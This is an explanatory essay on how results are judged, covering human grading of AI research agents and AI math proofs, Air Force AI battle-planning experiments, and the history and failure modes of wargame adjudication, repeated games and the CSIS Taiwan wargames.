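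There are still good reasons to believe the verdicts. Committees at NeurIPS often disagree, but mainly about papers near the borderline, and scores of 1 and 2 are far below it. Both graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, so they were not simply hostile to a different approach. They objected that the agents then abandoned good ideas after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same criticisms. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures.

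The AI reviewers were more lenient than the people, mostly giving a "Weak Reject", and one recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether the AI reviewers recognise good research, because those reviewers saw only bad papers. The human graders had no good papers to review either. The evaluators could have asked other researchers to answer the same questions in six days and mixed their papers in with the rest, as METR did with human patches. That would have been expensive, but it would have shown whether anyone could satisfy these graders in the time allowed.

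The evaluators also affected what the graders saw by giving the agents an extra 24 hours and telling them to rewrite their papers in more readable language. Both choices favoured the agents, which strengthens the case that the papers deserved rejection. But the study used only two questions, too few to estimate how often an agent would succeed.

### Referees for mathematical proofs

Mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct once they understand it, but understanding it can take a long time. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted (*First Proof*, 2026). For a week, anyone could try the questions with an AI system. The organisers set no formal grading scheme, and they found some solutions nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

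It was also unclear how much of the work the AI did. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI as saying that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising. Participants discussed the solutions on a public forum and reached an informal consensus about some of them. The organisers issued no verdicts, so experts had no official result to revise later.

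In *RMA* (2026), another team arranged its own grading of solutions to these questions. At least three experts assessed each problem's solutions independently, without knowing which system had produced them. A solution counted as correct only if all the experts said so and incorrect only if all of them rejected it. Anything else was "inconclusive". If each of three experts is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, 27 per cent of solutions will be inconclusive, but all three experts will be wrong on only 1 solution in 1,000. A majority vote would settle every case but give the wrong verdict on about 28 in 1,000.

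The organisers graded the second batch themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten new problems, which produced 39 solutions because a technical fault left one missing. The organisers labelled the solutions with random animal names and recruited 30 expert referees, two or three of whom read each solution. The referees could ask each other to clarify mathematical points but had to make their own judgements. An editorial board then decided on one grade for each solution.

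Referees used four grades, and the top two counted as a pass. Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to treat revisions as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error and would not need to check the correction themselves.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
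| A: ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| B: UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| C: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| D: Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

In the editors' summaries, referees sometimes disagreed over neighbouring grades, but never over whether a solution passed or failed. For example, the referees of one solution to Problem 8 debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions, both of which counted as a fail. The referees agreed more closely than conference reviewers usually do, probably because they gave most weight to correctness, for which mathematicians share a standard.

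That standard differs from a journal's standard for publication. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2 followed a recent paper by the mathematician Richard Schwartz, in places line by line, without citing it. Both referees complained, and the editors write that a journal would probably have rejected the solution immediately, but it passed because the mathematics was right. None of the three passing solutions to that problem gave Schwartz proper credit, so no system would have solved it if plagiarism had counted as failure.

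Abouzaid and colleagues report that the four systems together solved seven problems, more than any one of them solved alone. ProofCouncil answered nine problems, and six of its answers passed. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten. The seventh would be Problem 6, which ProofCouncil missed because of a technical fault but two systems built on the same model solved. For a mathematician who can afford only one system, that system's own score is more relevant than the combined total.

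Cost matters too. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) gives a template for claims about what AI can do in mathematics, with blanks for expense, human supervision, success rate and level of correctness. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five problems for $117, while ProofCouncil, which mainly used the same model, solved six for $3,186.

The organisers first tested the problems on several AI models and dropped two problems that turned out to be too close to existing results. The models tested included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Momus is built on, but not GPT-5.5 Pro, which the other three systems mainly rely on. This may have put Momus at a small disadvantage, and technical faults also affected its run. The referees did not grade anonymous human proofs alongside the AI ones, so the results don't show how many human solutions they would have sent back for revision.

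### What formal proof checking leaves to judgement

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, that can check a proof written in a formal language. It verifies that each step follows from earlier steps, definitions and accepted axioms. If the proof passes, nobody has to judge whether the conclusion follows, and a second run will give the same answer.

Formal checking would have caught some of the errors that the First Proof referees found. In its answer to Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem practically the same as the one it had to prove and attributed it to a paper that contains no such theorem. A proof assistant would have required a proof of the quoted theorem or listed it as an unproved assumption. On Problem 5, the same system cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, an error that the editors say a non-expert would struggle to notice.

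Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement means the same as the original question, because a system can produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The UCLA system did this on Problem 4, where it proved a weaker result. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which tests AI-based proof checking against the First Proof referees' reports, adds a separate step to check that a proof addresses the assigned problem. An AI model performs that step, so its judgement replaces a human's.

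Some questions have no single statement to check. Problem 3 asked for which probabilities a certain inequality holds. The mathematicians who set it could prove the inequality only for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for a different set of values, including 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and found counterexamples for others. Software could verify each of these results, but it took referees to decide that this partial answer deserved to pass. Problem 9 asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of some numbers, meaning a description of what they count. Referees called some of the correct answers slightly unnatural, which is a judgement of mathematical taste. Proof assistants also don't check whether an idea is new or whose work it came from.

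### The Air Force's planning experiments

Military planners can check a battle plan only by fighting the battle or simulating it, so they have no equivalent of a proof assistant. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, in which companies built AI tools to help with such plans. In the second, DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in July, six companies and one Air Force team wrote software to choose the best available weapon for a given target.

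Deb Henley, of an Air Force public affairs office, gives the official results in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. She reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people, but gives no accuracy figure for either. She adds that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The measured result is therefore 70 per cent, and the higher figure is what the Air Force expected from the adjustment. An adjustment chosen to fix known errors on one set of problems often helps less on new ones.

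Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the experiment, was more cautious. He told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that the weather is cloudy. He said that for the foreseeable future a person would have to check the plans, and that two weeks had not been long enough to build in the necessary checks.

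The error rate matters more when a tool produces more plans. Two of the companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 30 per cent were invalid, each tool would have produced more than 1,800 bad solutions, and a person who spent one minute checking each solution would need more than 100 hours per tool to find them. Henley's article doesn't say whether people judged all the solutions or only a sample, or whether they used software to do it.

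DASH 3, in September, covered whole courses of action, such as how to carry out an airstrike or protect a disabled ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce their options, 48 per cent of which were "viable and tactically valid". The best AI tool reached 97 per cent, and the tools produced plans in under a minute.

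The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, but neither Henley's article nor the press coverage in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* says:

- who the judges were, or how many judged each plan
- whether they knew which plans came from people
- what made a plan "viable" or "tactically valid"
- how often the judges agreed
- how many plans they rated
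- how the other AI tools scored.

These omissions matter because small changes in the criterion could change the result. For example, DASH 3's simulation did not fully include weather, and staff introduced some effects by hand, such as closed airfields. If the judges ignored cloud cover, a plan with the kind of mistake that General Claude described could have counted as viable. A judge who values completeness might also favour a neatly calculated plan from a computer over a hurried human one, even if both would work.

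Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team, gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them one hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the winning tool had reformatted all the data in it and translated the written parts for its software. The 48 per cent therefore measures how people did under pressure with unfamiliar material, not how well experienced planners would do in their own jobs.

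### Comparing the best system with the typical person

The 97 per cent is also the best score among several tools, while the 48 per cent appears to describe the human participants as a group. Comparing a top score with a group's result favours the AI side even if the judges are perfect, because the highest of several scores is partly luck.

If the 97 per cent score is a simple share of plans, rounded to the nearest whole number, it requires at least 29 plans (28 out of 29 is 96.6 per cent). Suppose judges rated 29 plans from each of the seven teams' tools, and every tool truly produces viable plans 90 per cent of the time. The highest-scoring tool would then score about 97 per cent on average, although it was no better than the other six.

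This kind of luck cannot explain the whole gap between the tools and people. If all seven tools had a true rate of only 48 per cent, the highest score among them would average about 60 per cent, still far below 97. Some of the tools were probably much better than people at this task, under these conditions and by the judges' criterion.

Real differences in skill between crews produce the same bias. Suppose that human crews' true scores average 48 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The best of seven crews would have a true score of about 68 per cent, and comparing the best tool with that crew rather than the average crew would reduce the gap from 49 points to 29. The Air Force could also compare averages, or publish all the scores and let readers choose which to compare.

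An air force can buy the best tool and ignore the rest, so it has good reason to care about the best score. But the winning score tends to overstate how good the tool is. To get a fair estimate, the Air Force would have to choose the best tool on one set of problems and test it on another. Judges who don't know where each plan came from should grade the tool's plans alongside those of experienced crews who have had the same time to prepare the data.

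## Adjudication in wargames and its recorded failures

The Air Force's judges had to decide, without seeing the battle, whether a battle plan would work. Wargame umpires have done the same since the 1820s, and some have written about how such judgments go wrong.

Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, follows the wargame designer Peter Perla in defining a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare that involves no real forces and in which opposing players' decisions affect events and events affect their decisions. By convention, Blue is the friendly side, Red is the enemy, and White is the control cell, which includes the umpires. In a typical turn, Blue and Red each write orders without seeing the other's. The umpires arrange the orders by time, find where they conflict, decide what happened, and tell each side only what its commanders would plausibly know. Each side then uses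 its report to write its next orders.

Chess doesn't need an umpire because the rules fix the result of every legal move. But if Blue sends bombers to attack a Red port in a wargame, somebody or something has to decide how many get through and what they hit. The ruling also affects later turns, since Red may call off an invasion if it has lost the port.

Umpires often have to work quickly. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a talk by Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication at the US Naval War College. In one of the college's large games, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. At two moves a day, umpires have about two hours for each move, and sorting the orders can take a third of that. If 20 umpires split the orders evenly, each would then have a little over two minutes per order.

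### From tables and dice to the umpire's judgement

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), modern wargaming began in Prussia, where a father and son named von Reisswitz developed a game called Kriegsspiel. The chief of the Prussian General Staff saw it in 1824 and recommended it to the whole army. The game's umpire used tables to look up how many casualties to expect from, say, musket fire at a certain range.

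*Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) describes the original tables as giving fixed losses without dice. However, the rules the younger Reisswitz published in 1824 had the umpire roll specially marked dice. The two methods can give quite different games. If a ship fires 100 rounds, each with a 25 per cent chance of hitting, a fixed table always gives 25 hits. With dice, the number would fall between about 17 and 33 in 95 per cent of games, if the shots are independent.

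Other armies took up wargaming after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870. Hanley (2017) writes in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* that as the practice spread, rulings based on the game director's judgement became more popular. The Prussian officer Julius von Verdy du Vernois made a well-known case for this in 1876, arguing that the tables and dice slowed the game down and that an experienced umpire could do without them. Prussia then had plenty of officers with recent experience of war.

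Wargamers now distinguish four main types of adjudication. The table is based on Turnitsa's descriptions, although he calls the consensual type "open".

| Type | Who or what decides | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Written rules or a computer model | Speed, and no need for a referee's opinion | Any move that the rules don't cover |
| Semi-rigid | An umpire who uses the rules but can depart from them | Data, with some flexibility | Time, because staff must run the model and also judge its results |
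| Free | The umpire's judgement | Rulings on any move, with an explanation of what success means | Time, and protection from the umpire's bias |
| Consensual | The players, through discussion | Reasons that everyone hears | Even more time, because everyone takes part |

Mouat's *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* lists variants such as rulings by a panel of military judges, by a vote, and by the senior officer present. A panel can average out individual errors, whereas junior officers may hesitate to challenge the senior officer's ruling.

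Rigid adjudication also depends on human judgement, because people write the rules. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla et al., 2004), a study for the research organisation CNA, includes an essay by Rubel about a student game in which a computer model decided the results of air combat. Blue's air commanders kept complaining about the results, and the staff found that the model made Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effective at night. A programmer had entered that figure before aircraft had infrared imaging and night-vision goggles, and nobody had updated it, so the model's rulings were repeatable but wrong.

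### Matrix games

In a matrix game, a format invented by Chris Engle, a player proposes an action and gives reasons why it should succeed, and the opponents give reasons why it should fail. The referee then sets a probability of success and rolls the dice. Turnitsa reports that the US Army War College has used games of this kind.

For example, Blue might try to persuade a neutral country to close its ports to Red. Blue argues that the country depends on trade with Blue and has closed its ports before. Red replies that it supplies most of the country's gas. If the referee finds Blue's case slightly stronger and sets the chance of success at 60 per cent, Blue succeeds if it rolls 60 or less on a hundred-sided die.

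The main attraction is that everyone hears the arguments and knows the odds. But the odds are still one person's opinion, and small differences compound when a plan needs several actions to succeed. A referee who gives each step of a three-step plan a 60 per cent chance gives the whole plan 22 per cent, while one who gives each step 80 per cent gives the plan 51 per cent. Both might have called each step "likely". Mouat recommends asking for a percentage whenever somebody calls an outcome "definite" or "impossible", and notes that English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30 per cent chance.

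The format could also reward players for arguing well rather than planning well. Some organisers rely less on one referee by averaging several people's probability estimates or taking a vote, but a good speaker can influence a whole group.

Jeremy Sepinsky, a game designer at CNA, defended adjudication by debate at the forum that Burns and colleagues describe. He considered it most useful for small games and for new subjects, where nobody knows what numbers to put into a model. He argued that more detailed combat models add little accuracy to a game's story, because the largest error comes from the players, who might decide differently in a real war. He acknowledged that the method works poorly for surveillance, space and cyber operations.

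### Downes-Martin's argument

Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the US Naval War College, thinks the usual methods fail on new problems. In *Adjudication* (2013), he blames two mistakes by game designers. They assume that adjudicators are impartial controllers when adjudicators are really the dominant players, and they treat the players' decisions as the main output of the game. His 2011 conference paper, also titled *Adjudication*, gives the full reasoning.

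When umpires adjudicate a tank battle, physics and the statistics of many earlier battles tell them which results are possible. They can then roll dice to select among these or choose the one that best serves the purpose of the game. For a strategic problem such as information warfare during a regional nuclear conflict, there are no past cases, so umpires first have to decide how the world works, then what happened, and finally what to tell each side.

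Adjudicators often have expert advisers, but Downes-Martin argues that nobody is an expert on a kind of war that has never happened. He also asks why the advisers aren't playing instead, if they know more than the players. He concludes that adjudicators know no more than the players and make up the rules as the game proceeds, and that their control over information makes them the most powerful people in the game.

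Reid Pauly, a political scientist, described an example of this power from a Cold War game at the Naval War College forum. The team playing the Soviet Union was one of the few to use nuclear weapons. It had submitted an order for a pre-emptive strike as a contingency, but never got to decide whether to carry it out. A participant at the forum suggested that the control cell should have asked the team first. Someone who read only the result would conclude that the players had chosen nuclear war, although the controllers may have made the final decision.

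Downes-Martin also argues that a player's decision in an imagined future crisis is poor evidence of what anyone would do in a real one. He cites psychological research suggesting that people cannot reliably predict what they would decide if they had different information. He thinks beliefs are a better guide, because people tend to keep them even when the evidence contradicts them. Analysts should therefore find out why players made a decision, what message they meant to send by it, and how the other side understood it.

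He recommends collecting the same information from adjudicators and their advisers and analysing their rulings as moves in the game. A 2009 nuclear wargame at the college collected this information from the players but did not analyse the adjudicators in this way. The Navy Warfare Development Command has since done part of what he proposed. At the forum, Will Startin said that its control cell counts as a player and that a lead adjudicator reviews the cell's decisions for fairness.

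The claim about power is convincing, because whoever decides what happened and who hears about it influences the rest of the game. But the claim about ignorance goes too far. Even in a new kind of war, ships have a top speed and aircraft need fuel, so an umpire who knows these limits can rule out many results.

Players' stated reasons are doubtful too, which complicates the case for studying them. According to the research that Downes-Martin quotes, people are unaware of the reasons that move them. He partly accepts this, warning that analysts cannot take people's statements about their beliefs at face value. Comparing the message that Blue meant to send with the one that Red received avoids some of the problem, because it reveals a misunderstanding even if neither side understands its own motives. But he only hypothesises that beliefs in a game predict behaviour outside it, and offers no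 test.

Analysing the adjudicators would show how much a result depended on them. It wouldn't show whether their rulings were realistic.

### The CNA and MORS catalogues

Weuve and colleagues define a wargame "pathology" as the reason a game fails to meet an objective that a game could have met. They look for pathologies in ten parts of a game, from its objectives and scenario to its audience. The pathologies most relevant to adjudication come from what wargamers call hand-waving, when controllers approve unrealistic moves or forbid realistic ones without recording it.

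Rubel's essay gives the example of an umpire who lets a brigade of marines join up with its equipment at sea, although nobody has shown that this is possible. He accepts that a game about future equipment may need such assumptions, but says umpires must keep track of them. Otherwise an assumption can reappear in the final report as a finding.

Another problem is lack of time, because a military game usually has to end on a fixed day. If play falls behind, the director skips ahead and assumes what the players would have done. The rest of the game then depends partly on the umpires' assumptions. Rubel writes that reports rarely, if ever, disclose this.

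Umpires can also mislead players by accident. In one large game that Rubel describes, a shared map sometimes used a single symbol for several Red units. When Blue destroyed some of these units, the overworked umpires reported the losses by text message but did not update the map. Blue's commanders stopped trusting the map altogether. An analyst who didn't know about the missing updates could have concluded that commanders distrust shared maps in general, when the problem was how the umpires had run this one.

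In 2017, a working group of the Military Operations Research Society (MORS) looked at deliberate deception. Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, describe how eight experienced wargamers worked out how they would rig a game to mislead a decision maker. Their methods included:

- putting supporters of the idea under test on the adjudication team
- letting the sponsor, who commissioned the game, lead Blue
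- using a computer model that nobody else could inspect
- boring the players, so that they wouldn't notice the deception
- leaving inconvenient events out of the report.

These catalogues rely on professional experience and do not estimate how often each failure happens. The MORS group says that wargaming has three risk factors found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: people who think they already know the answer, career pressure, and work that nobody expects to reproduce exactly. It adds that these factors do not prove anyone has cheated.

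### Pressure from sponsors and superiors

*The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) describes pressure on game directors from their own superiors, senior players and the sponsor. Downes-Martin once watched a senior leader and the sponsor's representative change the design partway through a major game, despite the director's objections. Information from before the change could no longer be matched with information from after it, so the result was less useful to the sponsor. In another game, a retired three-star officer redesigned the game while playing in it, and the director lacked the skill and courage to stop him.

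A sponsor can also distort a game by staying away. Downes-Martin describes a sponsor's staff who told him the main objective and saw no need for him to meet their boss. He insisted on meeting the sponsor, who flatly contradicted them. He advises asking sponsors in person what they want, why they want it, why they don't already have it and when they are leaving their post. The last question matters because a report that arrives after the sponsor has moved on may have no effect.

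If the director's superiors insist on a change during play, he recommends that the director explain the likely damage and the need to record the change in the report, then make the change if they directly order it. If a senior player refuses to return to the agreed design, he recommends stopping the game and bringing in the director's superiors and the sponsor. He also thinks the sponsor should not control the game's funding, so that the director has less reason to please the sponsor.

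### Proposed remedies

The MORS group proposed 29 remedies. These included an independent review board to examine the design, with the power to reject its assumptions, outside monitors to watch the staff during play, and an external archive to log every change to the data. The group also proposed keeping sponsors and other interested parties off the Blue and adjudication teams and inviting them to play Red instead. It suggested rotating players between teams in games with several stages, but did not suggest rotating adjudicators.

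Rubel wanted the Department of Defense or Congress to set up a "wargaming inspector general" to observe, criticise and report on major wargames. He thought sponsors' desire to control the results was probably incurable as long as large budgets, power and careers were at stake, and that an inspector general was the only possible response.

The simplest and most practical remedy is probably for umpires to write down their main assumptions with each ruling. An analyst can then discard any conclusion that depends on a doubtful ruling, even if nobody noticed the problem during the game. This takes time, and two minutes per order would not allow much explanation, so umpires might have to do it only for the rulings that changed the course of the game.

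None of these proposals comes with a comparison of games that used it and games that didn't. The MORS group also weakens its case for independence, because its definition of validity requires the sponsor to accept the game as valid. Gil Cardona, a member of the group, goes further and writes that a game should count as valid if the sponsor leaves satisfied and the objectives have been met. A sponsor who wanted a particular answer could be satisfied with a rigged game.

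### The Japanese game before Midway

In early May 1942, Japanese naval officers gamed their coming attack on Midway aboard the battleship *Yamato*. The best-known account is in *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan* (1955), by the former naval officers Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. When land-based American planes attacked the Japanese carriers in the game, Okumiya, one of the umpires, rolled dice and ruled that nine bombs had hit, sinking the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, cut the hits to three, so only the *Kaga* sank. The *Kaga* reappeared in the next part of the game. A month later, Japan lost both ships and two more carriers in the real battle.

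There are reasons to doubt the story, which seems to show an umpire suppressing an accurate warning. In *Shattered Sword* (2005), Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully used Japanese records to show that Fuchida's account of the battle's turning point was wrong. That doesn't disprove the story about the game, which Okumiya witnessed. But Fuchida and Okumiya were writing after a defeat that they blamed on overconfidence, and the story supported that explanation.

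Ugaki's first correction may also have been reasonable. In the real battle, the planes based on Midway scored no bomb hits on the Japanese carriers, and dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. Nine hits by land-based planes was therefore a poor forecast, even though both ships were in fact lost.

Bringing back the *Kaga* is harder to judge. The next part of the game covered later operations in the South Pacific, and the organisers may have wanted the full fleet available to rehearse them. That would have been sensible, provided that they also examined what losing a carrier meant for the first plan. Ugaki was chief of staff to the admiral whose plan the game was testing, so under the MORS group's rules he would not have been an adjudicator.

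### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sixty years later, the US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise costing about $250 million that combined live troops with computer simulation. Rubel's essay classes it as a large field exercise with some elements of a wargame. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded Red, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf region. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that Blue couldn't intercept them, and he attacked first, using missiles and small boats. The simulation counted 16 American ships sunk, including an aircraft carrier.

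The controllers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. According to Van Riper, they later told him to put air-defence radars where Blue could destroy them and forbade him to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. He stepped down as Red's commander during the exercise and complained that the organisers had scripted it to make Blue win.

The organisers denied rigging the result. The vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that stopping on the first day would have been wasteful, because restoring the fleet allowed nearly two more weeks of experiments. Thousands of live troops were waiting to take part on a fixed schedule. The organisers also said that artificial features of the exercise had left the fleet more exposed than it would have been in war. But in its own final report, made public years later, the command acknowledged that the organisers had eventually restricted Red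 so much that the ending was scripted.

Both sides have a point, because restoring the ships and restricting Red were different decisions. Restoring the ships was a reasonable use of an expensive exercise, and it did not erase the evidence that a surprise attack could succeed, as long as the report included that evidence. Restricting Red was reasonable for training troops to land, but it made Blue's later success weak evidence that Blue's methods would beat an unrestricted opponent. Weuve and colleagues warn against reports that a game "validated the concept". Their warning is particularly relevant here because the command was testing concepts it had helped develop.

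The two cases support Downes-Martin's view that controllers can be the most powerful players, but give less support to his explanation that adjudication fails for lack of data. In both cases, dice or a simulation produced the first ruling and the people in charge then overrode it, which more detailed rules would not have prevented.

### What a free umpire can do

The main defence of free umpiring is that players do things the rules don't cover. Pace, in *Seminar Gaming*, argues that some defence problems are too complex for an algorithm and need human judgement. A rule-writer could easily have left out Van Riper's motorcycle couriers, but an umpire can estimate how long a courier would take and what Blue could overhear.

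Players can also exploit rigid rules. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played a computerised training game with his radars off to stay hidden. He noticed that the computer changed from two-minute to 30-second turns whenever missiles were approaching, so he waited for the change, then switched on his radars and shot the missiles down. This worked every time, but it would be useless at sea, where no captain would have that information. A human umpire could have refused to let him use it.

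Pellegrino objected that expert umpires also follow rules, but keep them in their heads and derive them from their own varied experience. Naval officers have practised in peacetime for wars that hardly anyone has fought, and he doubted that anyone could tell him how to repel 20 bombers at sea. When players and umpires disagree, each side may be convinced that the other doesn't understand the subject.

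Free umpiring is easiest to defend when people can check its findings outside the game. In 1905, Major General J. M. Grierson and his staff umpired a five-month British game about a war between Germany and France. The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook reports that the Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days. Planners could check the shortage by counting the available ships, without having to trust Grierson's judgement about how the fighting would go. Britain reworked its plans for mobilisation and the Channel crossing.

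## Repeating wargames and validating combat simulations

Grierson's officers played their 1905 game once, and another group of officers might have fought the same war differently. It helps to judge a wargame separately on whether a second run would give the same result, whether the game can show what caused the result, and whether the result resembles real war, because a game can do well on one and badly on another.

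### Why one game is weak evidence

The result of a game depends on the players, the umpires and usually some dice. Running it once gives a single draw from all the results that the same design could have produced, and nobody knows how those results are distributed. Suppose Red loses. That one loss is statistically compatible with Red winning as much as 95 per cent of the time. Three losses in a row lower the limit to 63 per cent, and Red would have to lose 59 times in a row to bring it below 5 per cent. (At each limit, an unbroken run of losses that long would still happen one time in 20.)

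Rubel describes a board game at the US Naval War College in which a small Red force crippled a larger Blue fleet after four or five lucky rolls. Red scored a hit only on a one or a two on a ten-sided die. The probability of five hits in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, although about 1 per cent of games with 50 rolls will include such a streak. A Blue player complained that the dice had mattered more than the ships. Most wargames are played only once, but if the class had played this one a hundred times, it could have recognised the result as a fluke.

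A wargame is hard to repeat because the players remember what happened. If the organisers of Millennium Challenge had started again with the same commanders, Blue would presumably have watched for small boats. New players don't have this knowledge, but they differ in skill and habits, so a different result might be due to those differences. A large game also needs hundreds of people for days or weeks, and few sponsors will pay for that twice.

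### The Naval War College's games against Japan

Between the world wars, students at the Naval War College repeatedly played wargames in which the American fleet crossed the Pacific to fight Japan. The college's research department compared these games from 1927 to 1933, an unusually early attempt to learn from a series of games rather than a single one. New students arrived each year, so most players had not taken part in the previous year's games.

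These games were not strict repeats, because the fleets, rules and scenarios also changed. This makes it hard to explain differences between two years, but a finding that recurs despite these changes is less likely to depend on one umpire or one table. According to Rubel, the games repeatedly indicated that the fleet would need bases in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall Islands before it could relieve the Philippines. This conclusion rests largely on distance and fuel, which planners could check on a chart. Even so, the Navy took many years to give up the idea of sailing directly from Hawaii to the Philippines.

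Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, later wrote that the Naval War College had played out the war in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. Hindsight may have led him to overstate how well the games anticipated the war. He was also praising their variety, not claiming that any one game predicted what happened.

Counting how often a finding recurs can be misleading. Rubel describes a large military organisation that gave more weight to results that appeared in several games. These results were comments from senior experts, and the same experts tended to attend one game after another, so an expert with a favourite theory could make it look like a repeated finding. Rubel prefers to combine different findings, such as a command problem from one game and a weapons shortage from another, without giving weight to how often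 each occurred.

### Games designed as experiments

Some researchers design games so that many people can play them under controlled conditions. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) describes an online game about nuclear escalation from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Each of three players leads a country and uses cards to build cities or to launch conventional, cyber or nuclear attacks. The players can trade, negotiate treaties and send each other private messages. Fixed rules determine the results, so the game needs no adjudicator, and a database records every action. Researchers can look up whether players used nuclear weapons in a game and how early.

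In this method, researchers decide in advance what they will vary and what they will measure, then work out how many games they need. For example, suppose giving players a new weapon would raise the share of games with nuclear use from 30 to 45 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 163 games with the weapon and 163 without it, which would take nearly 1,000 players. Few organisations could bring that many people together in person.

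SIGNAL attracted thousands of players, but often fewer than three were online at once. Members of the research team took turns on "play duty", joining when somebody was waiting for a game. If a player lost connection, the others could wait or continue with a computer-controlled replacement. Research staff and computer players may behave differently from ordinary opponents, so analysts would need to separately examine games that included them.

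Most of the sessions used for research had paid participants, and about a third of all players were unpaid members of the public. The players' choices may be a poor guide to what a president would do. Whetzel and colleagues also imitated the look of commercial video games to keep people interested, which could encourage players to treat a nuclear strike as just another move. They had earlier tested a board-game version with subject experts, who played in one room, received detailed instruction and had more time to concentrate.

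The objection about realism is weaker when a game is used to study communication. CNA (2024) describes SCUDHunt, an online game from 2000 in which players managing different sensors search a map for hidden missile launchers. Rubel argues that command and control in such games is real even though the war is simulated. If one player sees a launcher and forgets to tell another, that is a real communication failure, and researchers can count such failures over many runs.

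### The Taiwan games

In January 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *The First Battle of the Next War*, which reports 24 runs of a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In most scenarios, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

The wargame's designers used the same rules in every run instead of relying on an umpire's opinion. According to the report posted on The Republic of Agora (2023), some rules used theoretical data on weapons, such as the number of missiles needed to cover an airfield, and others drew on history, including the landings at Normandy and Okinawa. The designers first ran a base scenario three times, using the value they judged most likely for each main assumption. They then varied the assumptions to see how the result changed.

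Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* summarises the three base runs. In two, the Chinese troops ashore failed to take a major city and ran out of supplies within ten days. In the third, they captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept it closed most of the time, and by day 21 the troops could no longer hold their position. China lost at least 90 per cent of its amphibious fleet in each run. It was defeated all three times for much the same reason, but three runs are too few to rule out a Chinese win rate of up to 63 per cent under these rules.

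The results varied more when the assumptions changed. Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023) describes outcomes ranging from a quick Chinese defeat to a long stalemate to a Chinese victory. According to the University of Navarra's *Conflict in the Strait of Taiwan*, the 24 runs fell into five groups: base, pessimistic, optimistic, one in which Taiwan fought alone, and one called "Ragnarok".

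The 24 runs are more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for estimating China's chance of winning. The share of runs that China won is not its chance of winning, because the designers chose how many runs to give each group. More runs with Taiwan fighting alone would have changed the share without changing anything about the war. If a rule overstates how many ships a missile sinks, it does so in all 24 runs, and another hundred runs would not correct the error.

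CSIS later ran a set of games on nuclear weapons. According to the text on The Republic of Agora (2024), in seven of the eight cases of nuclear use, Chinese teams used the weapons first because they were losing on Taiwan. The report warns against inferring a probability of nuclear use from the games, partly because they did not fully represent political leaders. CSIS's *Report Launch* describes another series, with 26 runs of a Chinese blockade.

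### NATO's four requirements

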